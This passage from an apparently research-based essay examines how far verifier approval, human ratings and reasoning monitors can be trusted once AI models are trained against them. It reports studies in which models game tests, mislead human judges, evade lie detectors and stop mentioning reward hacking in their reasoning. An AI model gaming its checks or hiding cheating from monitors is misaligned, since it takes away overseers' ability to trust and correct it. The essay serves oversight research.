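Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. Suppose a problem concerns non-negative whole numbers a and b with a + b = 1, and a translator writes "positive" instead of "non-negative". No two positive whole numbers add up to 1, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about a and b.

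These mistakes occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, including statements with no real content, statements that could not be proved and loopholes in the checking setup. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* also reports official benchmark statements that did not match the original problems.

That team used a language model to compare each formal statement with its informal version. This brings back the problem that formal proof was supposed to avoid, because a plausible but wrong translation can fool the model. But the task is smaller, because a person or model has to check one statement instead of every step of a proof, and a carefully checked statement can often be reused for many attempts to prove it.

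Formal checking can still be useful as a reward when the translation is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated a policy's most common answer into Lean and rewarded that answer only if a proof succeeded. The check had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. Even so, one policy trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on known answers.

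A formal proof also does not show that the reasoning written beside it is sound. A model could give a flawed explanation in ordinary language and then find a different, valid proof of the same theorem in Lean.

### What cannot yet be formalised

In mathematics, the main obstacles are practical. Sun notes that formal checking depends on libraries of definitions and earlier results, which people have to build and maintain. A new field may need a lot of preparation before anyone can state its central theorem in Lean. Naik and colleagues add that ordinary proofs are still hard to translate automatically because they are varied and ambiguous. These limits seem to be shrinking, since the newest models have near-perfect scores on Vals AI's formal-proof benchmark.

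Outside mathematics, often nobody can state the standard of correctness precisely. A list of axioms does not capture the evidence and judgement needed to decide whether symptoms justify a diagnosis, an experiment supports a theory or a historical explanation is convincing. Gupta and Joshi note that developers working on medicine, science and open-ended writing still rely on rubrics and LLM judges.

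A program can still check parts of such reasoning exactly. It can repeat a dosage calculation, run a statistical test or confirm that a decision follows a written rule, as in the experiment on access rules. These checks cannot establish whether the calculation used the right patient data, the test suited the experiment or the rule was a good one.

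## What is a verifier's approval worth once a model has been trained against it?

A verifier's approval is usually weaker evidence that a solution is correct after a model has been trained against it. Training makes the model produce more solutions that the verifier accepts, including unsound ones, so a growing share of the model's remaining errors are ones the verifier misses. The loss in evidential value depends on how much the false acceptance rate has risen, which can't be determined from the verifier's own scores.

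### The same verdict before and after training

Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and a verifier accepts 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted solution is sound:

P(sound | accepted) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

The developer then trains the model on the verifier's verdicts. Suppose the only change is that unsound solutions become more convincing, so the verifier now accepts 60% of them. The chance that an accepted solution is sound falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger models.

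| Share of all solutions that are sound | Sound share of accepted solutions, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79% | 39% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% |

Before training, the verifier's acceptance multiplied the odds that a solution was sound by 9, but after training it multiplied them by only 1.5. Rejections lost less of their value. A rejection multiplied the odds that a solution was unsound by 9 before training and by 4 afterwards.

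The example leaves out that real training may also improve the model. The share of sound solutions would have to rise from 50% to 86% for an accepted solution to be as trustworthy as before. An overseer might then reasonably trust the model's work, but mostly because most of its solutions are sound and only slightly because the verifier approved them.

The developer in this example would see the acceptance rate rise from 50% to 75%. It would rise just as much if the verifier's error rates had stayed fixed and the share of sound solutions had risen to 81%. The developer therefore cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the model has become much better or only more persuasive. The full training record is not enough either. Moya and colleagues prove that even an overseer who knows some accepted solutions are wrong cannot tell from that record which ones are.

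The jump to 60% is not inevitable, since the share of false acceptances stayed flat or fell during training in some of the earlier experiments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework might eventually help developers predict such changes, but for now an overseer has to measure the error rate again after training.

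### Do people make better judges?

People have one advantage over the verifier because a policy rarely trains directly on their verdicts. But training can still make wrong work more convincing to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which typically trains a policy on a reward model that predicts people's ratings.

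The team trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

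Thirty-five experienced readers, with the model's argument in front of them, then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After | All verdicts wrong, before training | After |
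|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than if they had guessed.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to mislead people.

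However, these numbers may not reflect ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. So the table is better evidence that hurried people can misjudge text from a badly designed training run than of how often standard training produces such text.

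The time limits were also short for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in three minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an expert would do with hours to check a proof.

Other work also finds that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, unverified claims rose by 55.6% and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements) rose by 57.8%. But removing the reward for persuasion does not guarantee that people can check the work. In the prover-verifier experiments, people became worse at judging solutions when training rewarded only right answers.

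### Penalising a model's private reasoning

Overseers can look for signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), in research from 2025 OpenAI tested monitors on a model that sometimes quit a set of tests early so that its code would appear to have passed. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%. When researchers penalised another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it still cheated, though less, and it no longer mentioned cheating.

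Google produced a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

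Over the training run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

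If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that went unmentioned would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

The reasoning still had some value as evidence, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks even at the end. But reasoning that didn't mention hacking had become less reassuring. If 20% of solutions were hacks at the start, and honest solutions never mention hacking, the chance that a solution with no mention of hacking was a hack would have risen from 2.7% to 10.9%.

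A model's private reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has penalised the model for mentioning cheating. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions. According to Naru News, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

### How scoring a proof differs

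A reader can judge a proof without knowing how the model found it. Penalising a proof for omitting a case may teach the model to supply the case or to disguise the gap, but a careful reader can still check which it did, because a disguised gap is still in the proof. Penalising a model for admitting in its private reasoning that it cheated, however, can remove the only visible sign of the cheating.

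Many process reward models score the same reasoning that the model uses to find its answer. A developer can instead leave the private reasoning unscored and have the verifier judge only the finished proof. The verifier's approval would then apply to the proof, and would not show how the model arrived at it. Google's comparison run suggests that private reasoning can stay informative under this arrangement, but it is only one small run.

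### Should training reward the steps at all?

Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that step-level supervision directly rewards a process that people endorse and makes reasoning easier to interpret. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce a bad process that happens to succeed. They did not train a policy on their verifier's scores, so they did not test how optimising against the verifier affects a model's reasoning.

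Later evidence supports their criticism of outcome rewards. In *ContextRL* (2026), a reward model with extra context judged that about 20,600 of the 230,000 responses from one pass through the training data reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. That is 8.9% of all responses, and about 16% of those with right answers if every response the reward model approved had a right answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct case for rewarding the reasoning. It examines whether a model uses its written reasoning and whether a reader could recover the answer from it.

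To measure use, they cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of the final answer after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A model that is sure of its answer before it writes anything, and stays equally sure throughout, has a CIR of zero.

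Sufficiency is measured by deleting the answer from the reasoning and asking another model to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks with outcome rewards. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. When the team added rewards for both measures, both improved, and accuracy was as high as with outcome rewards alone.

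These results show that reasoning can stop being informative even when training does not reward it. They are weaker evidence that rewarding reasoning makes it logically sound. The sufficiency measure only checks whether the answer can be recovered from the reasoning, so reasoning with missing steps can pass. Training also rewarded the same qualities that the team then measured, so an expert's judgement of the trained model's reasoning would be a better test.

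Critics of step-level supervision argue that it teaches a model to produce reasoning that looks sound to whatever is checking it, and that some checks should therefore stay out of training. The policies that earned high PRM scores without solving problems support this view, as does an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), in which an evaluator model answered questions about each solution and its answers set the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to make the evaluator answer "yes" about wrong solutions.

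However, giving the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts stabilised training and prevented that failure. A defender of step-level supervision can reasonably take this as evidence that the method can work but needs an independent check on correctness.

Training against a lie detector may also make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector, as the title of *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates. The detector in that study caught between 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed, and carefully chosen wording could still fool it. A model gains less from deception when the detector catches nearly all of it, but training still rewards any wording that reliably escapes detection.

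The disagreement is largely about whether the verifier can still distinguish sound reasoning from merely persuasive reasoning in the text the policy will write later in training. Withholding the verifier from training wastes useful feedback if it can, but if it can't, using it as a reward also makes it unreliable as a measure. The argument for withholding checks is strongest for private reasoning, where training can erase evidence that exists nowhere else. For proofs, a developer can reward the steps with one verifier and keep another out of training for evaluation.

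### A verifier kept out of training

A held-out verifier never supplies rewards, so training does not directly push the policy to exploit its weaknesses. In the earlier example, half the solutions are sound and the training verifier now accepts 60% of the unsound ones. If a held-out verifier accepts 90% of sound solutions and 10% of unsound ones, and the two verifiers' errors are independent, then 93% of the solutions that both accept are sound.

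The two verifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because an unsound solution that gets past the training verifier is probably more plausible than most. If the held-out verifier accepts half of those unsound solutions, only 73% of the solutions that both accept are sound, which is better than the 60% from the training verifier alone but well short of 93%. Developers should therefore choose a held-out verifier that differs as much as possible from the training verifier, such as one from another model family, and also check solutions with a program when they can.

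A held-out verifier can help detect exploitation of the training verifier. If the training verifier's scores keep rising while the held-out verifier's scores stall or fall, the policy may be learning to raise its score without reasoning better. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to make errors that both verifiers miss.

A held-out verifier gradually loses its independence if developers use it to make choices. A team that trains 20 versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest held-out score has selected partly for that verifier's mistakes. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but it grows with every comparison. Stopping training early is also an incomplete fix. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* notes that stopping when validation accuracy starts to fall can avoid the collapse but leaves the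 evaluator's weakness in place.

### Expert audits

Experts can measure what an approval is worth most directly by checking a random sample of the solutions the verifier has accepted. The share they find wrong estimates the chance that any other accepted solution is wrong.

A few random audits are enough to reveal a severe problem. If 40% of accepted solutions are unsound, as in the example after training, the chance that ten audits find no errors is only 0.6%. Rarer errors take more audits to detect. If 5% of accepted solutions are unsound, 59 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are unsound, the same chance requires 299 audits.

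These numbers hold only if the experts never miss an error. If they miss half, they need 119 audits instead of 59 for the same chance of detecting a 5% error rate. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs can be misled like anyone else. Auditors therefore need enough time and a reference solution, if one exists. They also need to sample from the current policy, since old audits go out of date.

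Auditing only accepted solutions can also miss a drop in the model's overall accuracy. The guarantees for Moya and colleagues' audit-based correction assume that the verifier accepts every correct solution. If it rejects some, the model can stop producing them, so its overall accuracy falls even as accepted errors become rarer. Checking some rejected solutions as well would reveal this.

Developers also have to decide whether to train on what the auditors find. Doing so can remove errors, but the policy may then learn which errors the auditors notice. A separate sample of audits used only for measurement gives a fairer estimate of the remaining errors, but it takes more expert time.

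### Rewording tests

A rewording test, like the one that removed 43% of a policy's gain from training, takes less work than having an expert judge each solution. A large drop in the training verifier's scores after rewording suggests that the scores depended partly on style.

Rewriting may lower any solution's score a little, so the developer should apply the same rewriting to solutions from before training. If it lowers the trained policy's average score by 0.17 and the untrained policy's by 0.02, the difference of 0.15 is a better estimate than 0.17 of how much the policy gained from wording alone. Someone also needs to check a sample of the rewrites, since the rewriting model might repair an error or introduce a new one.

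A small drop is only mildly reassuring, because an argument that omits a case will still omit it after an accurate rewrite.
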